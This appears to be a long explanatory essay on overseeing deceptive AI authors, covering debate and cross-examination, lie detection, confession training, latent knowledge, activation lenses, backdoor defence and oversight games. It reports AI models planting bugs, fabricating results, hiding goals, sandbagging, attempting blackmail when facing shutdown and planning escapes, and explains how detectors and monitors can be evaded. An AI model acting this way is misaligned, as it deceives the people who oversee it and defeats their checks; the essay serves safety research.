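A copy that is given only the question "What colour is country 7?" can't adjust its answer to fit the other copies' answers, because it doesn't know what the critic has asked them. The author must therefore settle every colour in advance, or its copies will give different colours for the same country. If three colours are not enough to keep all neighbours different, any complete list gives at least one pair of neighbours the same colour. The critic asks one copy about the first country in that pair and another copy about the second, and the judge only has to check that the countries are neighbours and that the colours match.

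The critic must know which pair to ask about, so the theorem assumes it can predict the author's answers. Evidence on how well models predict their own behaviour makes this doubtful for anything long. But the critic only needs to predict the answers when there are too many questions to ask them all. It could ask about each of a dozen vague terms, or even each of the four thousand lines of payment code.

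The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use cross-examination in a more limited way in their 2023 protocol, where honest debaters need only a realistic amount of computation. One use is to stop a debater from choosing convenient random numbers, as the author did when it simulated an implausibly lucky year in a factory. At each step, each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Neither copy has seen the other's number, so the result is random as long as at least one of them chose at random.

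*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses "cross-examination" for a simpler game, in which one debater performs a computation and the other points to a single faulty step. Results about that game don't show that questioning copies of the author exposes deception.

### Authors that keep to one story

An author that tells the same lie throughout never contradicts itself. In theory, the critic can still expose the lie by challenging the false step in the story, but in practice the critic also needs evidence that the judge can check.

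Suppose every copy of the author, a coding agent, says that a connection to an outside server is for error reports. The critic can inspect what the code sends and show the judge that it includes card numbers. The author can't then claim that the connection was always meant for fraud checks. But if the critic asks why the author chose that particular server, the code may contain nothing that contradicts a false answer. Questions about what the code does are therefore more useful than questions about the author's motives.

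A copy also inherits any plan the author made before being copied. Cross-examination is therefore good at exposing lies the author invents under questioning, but a lie prepared before the copying can be as consistent as the truth. Questioning also doesn't help with an obfuscated argument, because the author doesn't know where the error is either.

Barnes and colleagues think any dishonest strategy that defeats cross-examination will probably involve evasion. They answer that an author that won't commit to a claim can't use it later, because the critic can show the judge the refusal. This is fairly convincing, though an honest expert sometimes has to say that a question is badly framed, and the judge has to distinguish that from evasion.

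Repeated questioning can expose an inconsistent author, but honest authors can be inconsistent too. If an author gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, ten questions have about a 97% chance of exposing the inconsistency. If an honest author gives a careless answer 5% of the time, a critic that can ask ten times and choose which answers to show the judge still has about a 40% chance of finding a contradiction. The judge therefore has to decide whether a contradiction matters to the argument.

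### Copies that need to agree without being predictable

An author does best if all its copies give the same answer and the critic can't predict it. Barnes and colleagues think the game therefore has no *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose if they make different moves, and they can't coordinate secretly.

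If two teammates each choose rock, paper or scissors at random, their moves will differ two times in three. A team that always plays rock beats such a team, but loses to one that always plays paper, which loses to one that always plays scissors. Training might cycle in the same way. The later protocol by Li and colleagues avoids this problem, but only for arguments that still hold despite a few errors.

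People can't copy themselves, so Barnes and colleagues suggested an untested version with teams of two, in which one person from each team debates while the other waits outside. If debater A suspects that B changed an answer to suit the debate, B's partner comes in, reads B's private notes up to the relevant point and answers the same question. A's partner then reads the whole debate and tries to tell which answer came from B's partner. If A's partner guesses correctly, A's team wins the debate.

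Readers objected that a team that expects to lose should always issue a challenge, because a blind guess is right half the time. One reader proposed using yes-or-no questions instead, with B losing if the two answers differ. But A could then ask something so obscure that two honest people would disagree about it, or B's team could agree to answer "yes" to everything. Randomly reversing some questions would prevent B's team from doing this, unless it could tell which ones had been reversed.

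Another objection is that the debate resembles a guessing game in which B is supposed to have a secret word in mind but could keep changing it to fit the answers so far. Comparing B's notes with the final word would expose this, but asking "Is there a word in the notes?" would not, because the notes could contain an instruction for B's partner to pretend that there is one. An AI author could similarly plan, before the developer copies it, to behave as though it had a settled answer.

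### Asking models that have a reason to lie

One way to question a model that may be lying is to ask it about things unrelated to the suspected lie, an approach from a 2023 paper cited in *The Geometry of Lies* (2026). In more recent experiments, researchers have asked about the lie itself.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 in five situations where the models often lied. Training the models on examples of honest answers to unrelated questions raised their average rate of honesty from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Results varied a great deal between the five situations.

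| What the model hides | Why it lies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer to a multiple-choice question | The user implies that they want to do harm | Near or above 80% honest |
| A fact it knows | Its assigned role, such as campaign worker, puts pressure on it to lie | Near or above 80% honest |
| A coded instruction it is following | Researchers trained it to deny this | Near or above 80% honest |
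| Its ability to solve mathematics problems | Researchers trained it to do worse without a password | 58% of the unlocked model's performance |
| A goal of exploiting biases in the system that scores its answers | Researchers trained it to hide the goal | 36% honest |

The hidden goal in the last row is the case closest to deception by a scheming author, and it was the hardest to get the model to reveal. Prompting without training produced honest answers only 10% of the time. But Wang and colleagues warn that they can't be sure how well the model understands its own goal, so some of its failures may not be lies.

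The researchers also asked the models to judge whether transcripts of their own answers contained falsehoods. Given one lie and one honest answer, an untreated model rated the lie as more suspicious about 82% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Honesty training raised this to 88%. Asking the model about a quoted transcript generally worked better than asking it a follow-up question in the same conversation, and telling it that it had written the transcript made no difference. So in this experiment, having a copy of the model review the transcript was at least as useful as questioning the author. But the researchers had trained some of these models to lie without training them to defend their lies elsewhere, and a capable deceiver might do both.

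### Training the author to report on itself

An alternative to building a better critic is to train the author to report its own deceptions. The author doesn't have to search for a flaw it inserted, and the judge can easily check a confession that identifies the flawed line.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In half, the model gave a false answer to a school-level question and then admitted it when asked, and in the rest it answered correctly and confirmed this. The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address, and told it to keep the objective confidential.

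The untrained model never admitted to having a secret objective, while the trained model almost always did (F1 score of 0.98) and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Asking what the objective was recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. Starting with a multiple-choice question and moving on to open ones worked best.

The training worked much less well when the model only read the false answers and did not learn to give them itself. The training also had to match the model's beliefs. On hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, teaching it to call its mistakes false removed most of the benefit. Teaching it to report its beliefs, even mistaken ones, restored much of the benefit. This may be difficult with a more capable author, since the developer would have to know what the author believes.

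Li, Phuong and Tan also left the author unchanged and trained only a copy, which they questioned about the author's transcripts. The copy detected secret objectives slightly less often and revealed fewer details, but it still did far better than the untrained model. A developer could use such a copy as a critic without altering the product. However, in all these tests the secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so a developer with access to them could simply read it. The experiment measures whether a model will repeat a secret it has read, which may be easier than getting it to disclose an aim it acquired in training.

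OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a similar method that can cover any answer. After responding to a user, a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a separate report for the developer that lists what the answer should have done, whether it did so, and where the model was unsure. A second model rewards the report only for honesty, and the report has no effect on the reward for the answer. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without getting the counts right, then stated in its report that it had not complied.

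Rewarding confessions separately from the work avoids the conflict that Christiano found when he considered rewarding an author for explanations, because the author can disclose a flaw without losing the reward for the work. It also means that confessing a flaw doesn't discourage it. OpenAI deliberately trained a model with a weak scorer that the model could fool. As the model learned to fool the scorer, its answers became less accurate but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its violations.

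Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI reports a 4.4% chance that the model broke its instructions and didn't confess. This appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of *violations* that went unreported would be higher. It would be about 9% if the model broke its instructions in half its answers, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them. OpenAI found that almost all the missed cases came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

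### Why a determined deceiver may not confess

OpenAI thinks training produces honest confessions because it is usually easier to give a truthful account backed by evidence than to invent one that convinces the scorer. That seems reasonable for a model that cheated on a word count, but an author that plans to steal card numbers has probably already invented a cover story to deceive the critic. If the scorer can't tell that the story is false, it will reward the report as honest.

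The author may also care about what happens after the confession. During training, it loses nothing by confessing, but in actual use the engineer will read the confession and remove the line that copies card numbers. An author that wants the theft to succeed therefore has a reason to stay silent that a model taking shortcuts for reward lacks. Li, Phuong and Tan acknowledge that their instructions to keep a secret may have given the model only a weak reason to hide it.

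A deceptive author could also confess to something minor. To test this, Li, Phuong and Tan gave the model an innocent second objective that it could use to explain suspicious behaviour. It used this excuse in 10% to 32% of the interrogations, but the excuse made no difference to how much of the real objective came out in three of the four tasks. The excuse concealed more when the researchers wrote the beginning of Claude Sonnet 4's answer ("My secret objective is") and let it continue. This method revealed every detail when the model had no excuse, but when it had one, it mentioned the excuse in at least 97% of the trials, and the share of real details recovered fell by 40% to 48% in three of the four tasks.

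A confession is much stronger evidence of sabotage than the lack of one is of honesty. If one code change in a thousand contains sabotage and the author confesses to half of the cases when questioned, a failure to confess lowers the chance of sabotage only from 0.1% to about 0.05%. A developer can't easily measure the real confession rate, because an author might admit every flaw the developer planted as a test and still hide its own sabotage.

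A question may still be useful when the answer is a lie, because the developer can examine the model's internal activity as it answers. *Did you lie?* (2026) trained a simple classifier on this activity as models answered yes or no when asked whether they had lied. Its median balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest statements, was 0.82 across the models tested. Asking instead whether the answer was honest or truthful gave 0.79. Such questions may not always add much. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) added a scripted exchange, in which a user asks whether the model responded truthfully and the model answers "Yes", before running its lie detector. This had little effect overall. For Llama models, it greatly improved detection on one dataset and made no difference on another, while for Qwen models it made detection somewhat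 worse.

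## Whether the author's knowledge can be read from its internals

An author that lies under questioning may still have to compute the truth to lie well. A critic that could read this computation from the author's weights and activations wouldn't need honest answers from the author. It would also largely solve the problem of informed oversight, because it would know what the author knew. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to train a critic to report what the author knows rather than merely what a person would believe.

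### A diamond and a camera

In their example, an AI runs a vault that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the vault's machinery. The AI contains a *predictor*, which predicts what the camera will show next, given the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

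Some sequences only look good, such as replacing the diamond with a fake or putting a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. The owner could install more cameras, but a capable AI might find a way round those too.

But the predictor could hardly predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken it unless its activations somehow represented the trick. If the owner could ask "Is the diamond still in the room?" and get an answer that accurately reflected this information, they could reject the plan without understanding the trick. Getting a model to report such knowledge honestly is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

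In the payment-code example, the passing tests and clear description correspond to the video, and the stolen card numbers correspond to the missing diamond. The engineer sees only the reassuring evidence, but the author's activations may also represent the theft.

### Two reporters that pass the same test

An obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions in words. Developers would train it on cases where people are sure of the answer, such as clumsy thefts by a weak AI, and hope it still answers honestly in harder cases.

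Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training can't distinguish. The *direct translator* finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the point that contains the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

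| What happens to the diamond | What a person watching believes | Direct translator: "Is it there?" | Human simulator: "Is it there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches it | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it from behind a fake screen | It is there | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the third row, and developers can't train on cases like it because the people supplying the answers would get them wrong. Adding more examples like the first two rows doesn't help, and if people sometimes make mistakes in those examples, training will favour the human simulator, which reproduces the mistakes.

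Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it might produce a human simulator, because they want a method that still works for AIs far more capable than people. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would necessarily produce a human simulator or that it would fail on today's coding agents.

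### Helping people to understand more

A person can provide correct answers in harder cases by operating the vault, trying to fool other people and then saying what happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitated this observer would give the wrong answer, and training on the operator's account would correct it.

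A critic looking for a planted flaw is in the observer's position. If it considers three of the hundred vulnerabilities at random, it has a 3% chance of including the right one, but it will find the flaw if it has time to consider them all. The same thoroughness makes the training method fail, because a reporter could pass every test the operator can devise by simulating a tireless person who checks all hundred, and still miss an attack based on something no person knows. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts the computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that people haven't discovered.

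They next consider having AI assistants teach people such facts. The assistants might propose hypotheses, help with experiments or debate each other, and people could then answer questions about attacks they would not have understood before. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that these assistants are honest and that methods such as debate have no other difficulties.

Even so, they find a counterexample, which they call "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. Each adjustment only has to improve the network's predictions, and nobody has to be able to explain it. Debate and other kinds of explicit inquiry produce knowledge that someone can state and support with reasons. There is no particular reason to expect the two processes to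 need the same amount of computation to reach the same knowledge. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that takes only slightly more resources than training the predictor. People and their assistants may never discover some of what the predictor learns within that limit. A reporter that simulates a well-assisted person would then miss a theft that depends on this undiscovered knowledge.

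A more speculative remedy is to search directly for the change in people's understanding that would most improve their predictions. But the best way to predict the video may not use ideas such as "diamond" or "thief". People who adopted it could predict every frame and still not know how to answer the original question.

### What an equally capable critic may lack

An equally capable critic is in much the same position as these assistants. If it is a copy of the author, gradient descent has given it the same unstated knowledge, and it may even represent a trick internally as it reads the work. But it can help the judge only by stating an objection and supporting it. So in practice, the critic may lack the same facts as the human, even if its activations contain them.

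Debate training might not correct this. The developer rewards the critic when the judge accepts its objections, much as the developer in the vault example rewards a reporter for giving answers that match people's. A true objection that the judge can't follow earns no reward, so training does little to teach the critic to express it.

The difficulty of reading the author's knowledge from its internals is a smaller problem when people would understand the deception once they saw it. A connection that sends card numbers to an outside server is easy to explain, and the author probably represents it in terms a programmer would recognise. The difficulty is more worrying for work whose consequences only a trained network can predict well, such as the design of a new protein.

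### Making honesty the easier answer

If the two reporters give the same answers in training, a developer could try to tell them apart by how they reach those answers. Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties that might discourage a human simulator.

| What the developer penalises | Why it might favour the direct translator | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason | Translating the concepts of a very large predictor may be more complicated still |
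| Computation | The direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done | Simulating people may be cheap in the training cases |
| Waiting for the predicted video | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the final video | Once a thief has tampered with the camera, the reporter can tell what people will believe before it knows whether the theft takes place |
| Working with many different predictors | The human simulator needs only the video, so it works with almost any predictor | A human simulator can memorise one predictor and talk nonsense with all others |
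| Inconsistent answers across cases | The human simulator reports tampering only when people could notice it | A human simulator can learn to make its answers look consistent |

They are more hopeful about limiting computation, especially when combined with consistency checks, than about penalising complexity. They couldn't rule out a set of training cases in which honest translation would be the correct way to answer that takes the least computation.

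### What a critic can do with weights and activations

A critic with access to the author's weights and activations can see every number the author computed, but it still has to learn what the numbers mean. It can also run experiments that questioning doesn't allow, such as removing a pattern from the author's activations and seeing whether the author's behaviour changes.

The simplest reader is a *probe*, a small classifier that developers train on examples of a model's activations, each marked as honest or deceptive. It calculates a score

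$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

where *h* is the list of activations, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The probe flags a statement when *s* is above some threshold. Even the similar classifier in *Did you lie?*, with its median balanced accuracy of 0.82, would probably raise mostly false alarms if deception is rare. A probe like this could help a developer decide what to review first, but it couldn't justify rejecting the author's work.

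A probe can also be a small-scale human simulator. If people decided which training examples were false, the probe may have learned to recognise what people think is false. Testing it on more examples labelled by the same people wouldn't reveal this.

A critic might instead be a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Li, Guo and colleagues' results suggest that a copy of the author, or a closely related model, would describe the author's activations well. But their models described what individual patterns represent, which is far from determining whether the author is deceiving someone. A model that learns to detect deception this way is a reporter in Christiano and colleagues' sense, so it could do well in training as either a direct translator or a human simulator.

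### Words that a model is ready to say

A method that Anthropic published in July 2026 doesn't need examples of lies to train on. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which turns the activations at one point in a network into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, either immediately or later. It works as follows:

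1. The researchers run the model on a thousand ordinary texts.
2. At each layer of the network, they calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones.
3. They average these effects over all the texts, which gives a single table of numbers, or matrix, for each layer.
4. To read new activations, they multiply them by this matrix and apply the model's usual last step, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score.

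In symbols, the matrix for layer ℓ and the resulting word scores are

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{scores} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where *h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the activations at layer ℓ and word *t*, *t*′ is the same word or a later one, and *W<sub>U</sub>* is the matrix the model already uses to choose its next word. Averaging over many texts picks out what the activations generally dispose the model to say, as opposed to how it happens to use them in one text.

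Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives evidence that the model uses what the lens displays. When Claude completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the readout, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has independently replicated some of the findings on a model with publicly available weights.

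The lens could help a developer distinguish a critic that missed a flaw from one that noticed it and didn't report it. When Claude read code containing a bug that nobody had pointed out, "ERROR" appeared in the readout. In an audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent research on how AI models work internally, and the auditing AI returned false results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its team in this field. The model didn't mention these results and instead reported research progress it had made up. As the model read the false results, the readout contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently recognised the deception without reporting it, which its answer alone would not have shown.

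In another test, the researchers wrote the start of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer so that it chose an option the model had previously rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the readout, yet the model still argued for that option in 88% of cases. A critic that starts by approving a piece of work might similarly keep defending it despite an internal objection.

### What the lens finds in deceptive models

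During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in an operating-system kernel, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens revealed the planted bug at about the time the model decided to insert it. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, its readout contained "panic" as the model changed its plan, and "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception.

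The researchers also examined a model that colleagues had deliberately led to misbehave by training it on documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then letting it practise. They gave four versions of the model 40 ordinary coding requests and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" ranked in the top ten. One request was for a function that checks whether a credit-card number is valid. When the researchers made the answer start with "I", the readouts of the three versions trained on the documents contained "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while the readout of a clean version contained "code" and "request". Across all 40 requests, the clean version showed almost none of the suspicious words at this point. The signal in the other versions was weaker when they began the answer in their own way.

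This would give a critic reason to suspect the author, but it wouldn't locate a flaw. The suspicious words appeared even for the half of the requests that didn't mention any tests on which the model could cheat. It also isn't clear how far the words reflect an intention to deceive. They were already common after the model had trained on the documents but before it had practised cheating, so some may reflect what the documents were about.

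A second model had a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the system that scored its answers. Questioning revealed this kind of goal only 36% of the time, even after honesty training. With the lens, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words on all three kinds of prompt, including neutral questions such as what 17 times 23 is. They never appeared for a comparison model without the goal. However, the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have to notice them among ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

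The same word can also appear for different reasons. "Fake" appeared when Opus 4.6 invented a bug, when Opus 4.5 recognised someone else's false search results, and when Sonnet 4.5 noticed that a test scenario was artificial. An alarm triggered by this word would therefore flag an honest critic that had just caught a dishonest author.

In that scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model's output called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs (7%). A critic might likewise report planted flaws more readily because it recognises a test, and a developer could check for this with the same method.

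Some deception may not show up in the readout. According to Anthropic, the patterns that the lens reads account for less than a tenth of the network's activity, and much of what a model does well doesn't depend on them. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" as Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude said the language was French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers warn that a model might also misbehave automatically if it is well practised at it. An author that had hidden similar flaws thousands of times in training might therefore leave less trace than one planning to hide a flaw for the first time.

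### The shortage of certain examples

To measure how often a deception detector is right, researchers need some statements that are known to be deceptive and others that are known to be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such examples for *strategic* deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

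Behaviour that misleads people may be only a habit. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets it into the garden. Watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical would help show which explanation is right.

Smith and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty about an AI that learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself. Its training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The AI learned to convey its preference without being penalised by describing applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned this each time, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but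 they wouldn't be sure without further investigation, so it is unclear whether a good detector should flag these summaries.

Models are reluctant to deceive, so researchers often put them in fictional scenarios that encourage it. The model may then be playing a role without intending to mislead anyone, and a probe trained on such examples may learn to recognise role-play rather than deception. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be honest. It is similarly unclear whether the model trained on documents about cheating learned a strategy or only a reflex.

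Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. Researchers could test only whether a model says something it believes to be false, or they could use its written reasoning to decide whether it was being deceptive. Smith and colleagues think relying on written reasoning is sound for current models. They expect such methods to help but not to be sufficient.

A critic that names a flawed line avoids part of this difficulty, because a developer who planted the flaw can check whether the critic found it without knowing what any model intended. The shortage of examples matters more when the critic has found nothing wrong in the work and relies on a detector for evidence that the author is hiding something. That is also when the developer would most like to know how reliable the detector is.

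### What a defender can do in theory

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls a model's training can hide behaviour in it that no efficient inspection will find. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, look for conditions in which the defender does better. They study backdoors that change a model's behaviour on a particular input, the *trigger*. Their defender doesn't have to certify the whole model and only has to decide whether the input it has just received is a trigger. The game has four steps:

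1. The attacker chooses a function that answers every input with 0 or 1, and decides how likely each input is.
2. Chance selects one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker alters the function so that its answer to the trigger changes, while its answers to all but a fraction *ε* of inputs stay the same.
4. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

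The trigger must be random because an attacker that could choose it would pick two functions that differ on one rare input, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability of about

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - c\,d\,\varepsilon\right)$$

where *c* is a constant that depends on the details and *d*, the *VC dimension*, measures how flexible the attacker's functions are. It is the largest number of inputs for which such functions can produce every possible combination of answers, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of weights.

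Suppose *d* is 1,000 and the attacker alters the answers to one input in ten million. The defender runs the suspect function on about two million random inputs and trains a new model on the answers. This sample has at most a 20% chance of including an altered answer, so the new model usually learns the original behaviour. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and takes a majority vote of the new models on the input it received. If the vote differs from the suspect function's answer, the defender reports a trigger. With enough repetitions, the defender wins at least 99.85% of the time.

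This defender doesn't have to understand the function or be smarter than the attacker. Its strategy takes exponential time in general, but a fast version exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently.

For some functions, defence is even easier than learning. A decision tree sorts inputs into branches using a series of yes-or-no questions, and each branch ends in an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, an input has about a one in a billion chance of following a particular branch of 30 questions. In a tree with 1,024 branches, the chance that an ordinary input follows any branch of 30 or more questions is less than one in a million. An attacker who wants to change the answer for only a few inputs generally has to add a long branch, so the defender can count the questions on the branch an input follows and report a trigger if there are unusually many.

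Christiano and colleagues call this a *mechanistic* defence because it uses the way the function reached its answer. They think it might work better against a deceptive AI than retraining would, because it could look for the part of the computation in which the AI concludes that it is no longer in training. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why retraining is unlikely to be enough. A deceptive AI works out when it can safely misbehave, rather than misbehaving on a random input, and a new model trained from scratch might learn to do the same. The J-lens readouts of "fake" and "fictional" suggest that a model's reasoning about whether it is being tested is sometimes visible.

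But looking for rare activity in individual components isn't enough. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor that changes its answer on only one input. When the formula runs on random inputs, each component receives every one of its possible input combinations at least one time in eight. A monitor that examined the components one at a time would therefore detect nothing unusual when the trigger arrived.

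A developer could likewise monitor what the payment code does with each transaction instead of trying to prove that all four thousand lines are harmless. But the author chooses which transactions will trigger the theft, so the guarantee for random triggers doesn't apply.

Knowing how the attacker made the function can help the defender even in the cryptographic case, because the defender can easily find the backdoor with the secret key the attacker used to hide it. The Alignment Research Center suggests that observing the whole training process might similarly help developers detect a deceptive AI. Unlike a critic that receives only the finished weights, a developer has the author's training data and can keep earlier versions of the model for comparison, as Anthropic's researchers did with the model that learned to cheat.

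## How critics have done against deliberately deceptive authors

Researchers have also tested critics against authors they had instructed or trained to deceive. These contests avoid some of the uncertainty about what a model intends, because the researchers know which work is flawed. But a critic's win can be weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because some contests let a critic win by flagging everything, and an author that has never practised against its critic is easier to catch.

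### Separate ratings for deceiving and for catching

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to catch it. They paired every author with every critic and summarised the results with *Elo ratings*, which chess players also use. If the critic's rating is *E*<sub>critic</sub> and the author's is *E*<sub>author</sub>, the critic wins with probability

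$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{author}} - E_{\text{critic}})/400}}$$

The critic's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its rating and the author's. It wins half the time if the ratings are equal, 24% of the time if the author is 200 points ahead, and 9% of the time if the author is 400 points ahead.

Each model gets two ratings per game, one as author and one as critic, because a good liar may be a poor critic. Engels and colleagues then compare these with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They use the Arena rating as a rough measure of general capability. They expect skill at a game to stay flat among very weak models, which can't play it at all, then rise in a straight line as general capability increases, and level off when no better play is possible, as in noughts and crosses.

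The straight part shows what happens at equal capability and how fast the critic's chances fall as the author pulls ahead. Let *a* be the author's advantage in the game when both models have the same general capability, *D* the author's lead in general capability, and *m* the number of game points an author gains per point of capability. Then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(a + mD)/400}}$$

The table uses invented values. It assumes that the critic has a 400-point advantage between equals, so *a* = −400.

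| Author's lead in general capability | *m* = 0 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 200 | 91% | 76% | 50% |
| 400 | 91% | 50% | 9% |

A critic that nearly always catches deception by an equally capable author may do almost as well against a somewhat stronger author, or may be of little use, depending on how much capability helps an author deceive.

### Backdoors, parlour games and imaginary escapes

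*Backdoor Code* is the game closest to reviewing the payment code. The author receives a correct solution to a programming-competition problem, lists five ideas for a hidden fault, inserts the most promising one and supplies an input that triggers it. The altered program must still pass tests that the author hasn't seen. The critic reads the program without its comments and judges five times whether it contains a backdoor, and the majority verdict counts.

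In one successful attempt, GPT-4o altered a program that tracks garbage left over from one day to the next. The new version drops the leftovers on the second-to-last day, but only if that day's amount leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by a certain number. Only three of the critics noticed the change.

Critics had the advantage overall. Even the strongest authors won little more than half their games against the weakest critics. But authors improved quickly with general capability, while critics hardly improved. Suppose an author's score in the game rises by 1 point for each point of general capability, and a critic's rises by a quarter of a point. A critic that starts 300 points ahead of an equally capable author loses that lead once both models gain 400 points of capability. The blog version of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* warns that a future model could be better at this game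 as an author than as a critic.

That warning may be too pessimistic, because the stronger authors produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no more likely to fool a given critic. The game counts a failed attempt as a win for the critic. Suppose an author produces a working backdoor half the time and the critic catches 40% of those. The critic wins 70% of the games. If the author learns to produce a working backdoor every time, the critic wins only 40%, even though the author is no better at hiding backdoors and the critic is no worse at finding them. After that, the author can't win more games by producing working backdoors more often.

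The win rates also don't account for false alarms. Every program that reaches the critic contains a backdoor, so a critic that flagged everything would never lose. The only things the author knew that the critic didn't were what it had changed and which input would trigger the fault, and the author had no chance to practise against the critic. Engels and colleagues add that most successful backdoors were simple conditional statements that would usually be obvious to a human reviewer.

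The other three games gave different patterns.

| Game | What happens | Effect of greater general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them | Both sides improve, the villagers faster |
| Debate | Two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge who hasn't read the source | The judge improves, the debaters hardly change |
| Wargames | An AI at a fictional company plans an escape while a monitor tries to prevent it | The monitor improves, the escaping AI hardly changes |

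The debate result is encouraging about judges but doesn't compare an author with a critic, because both debaters count as deceivers and the judge counts as the overseer. On one of the four question sets, neither judges nor debaters clearly improved.

In Wargames, a third AI narrates the story and decides who won. A scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma appeared in about 12% of the stories, usually as the person the escaping AI tried to manipulate. The outcomes may therefore depend partly on the narrator's habits. Engels and colleagues also caution that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping.

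### Chains of nearly equal overseers

A developer that can't trust a critic as capable as the author could approach the author in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next if it passes. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Each contest is between near-equals, but the critic has to win all of them. If both roles gain 1 game point per point of capability, the chance that a chain of *n* equal steps succeeds is

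$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(a + D/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

The table gives this chance when the final author is 800 points more capable than the first critic.

| Steps | Critic has a 400-point advantage between equals | Neither side has an advantage between equals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
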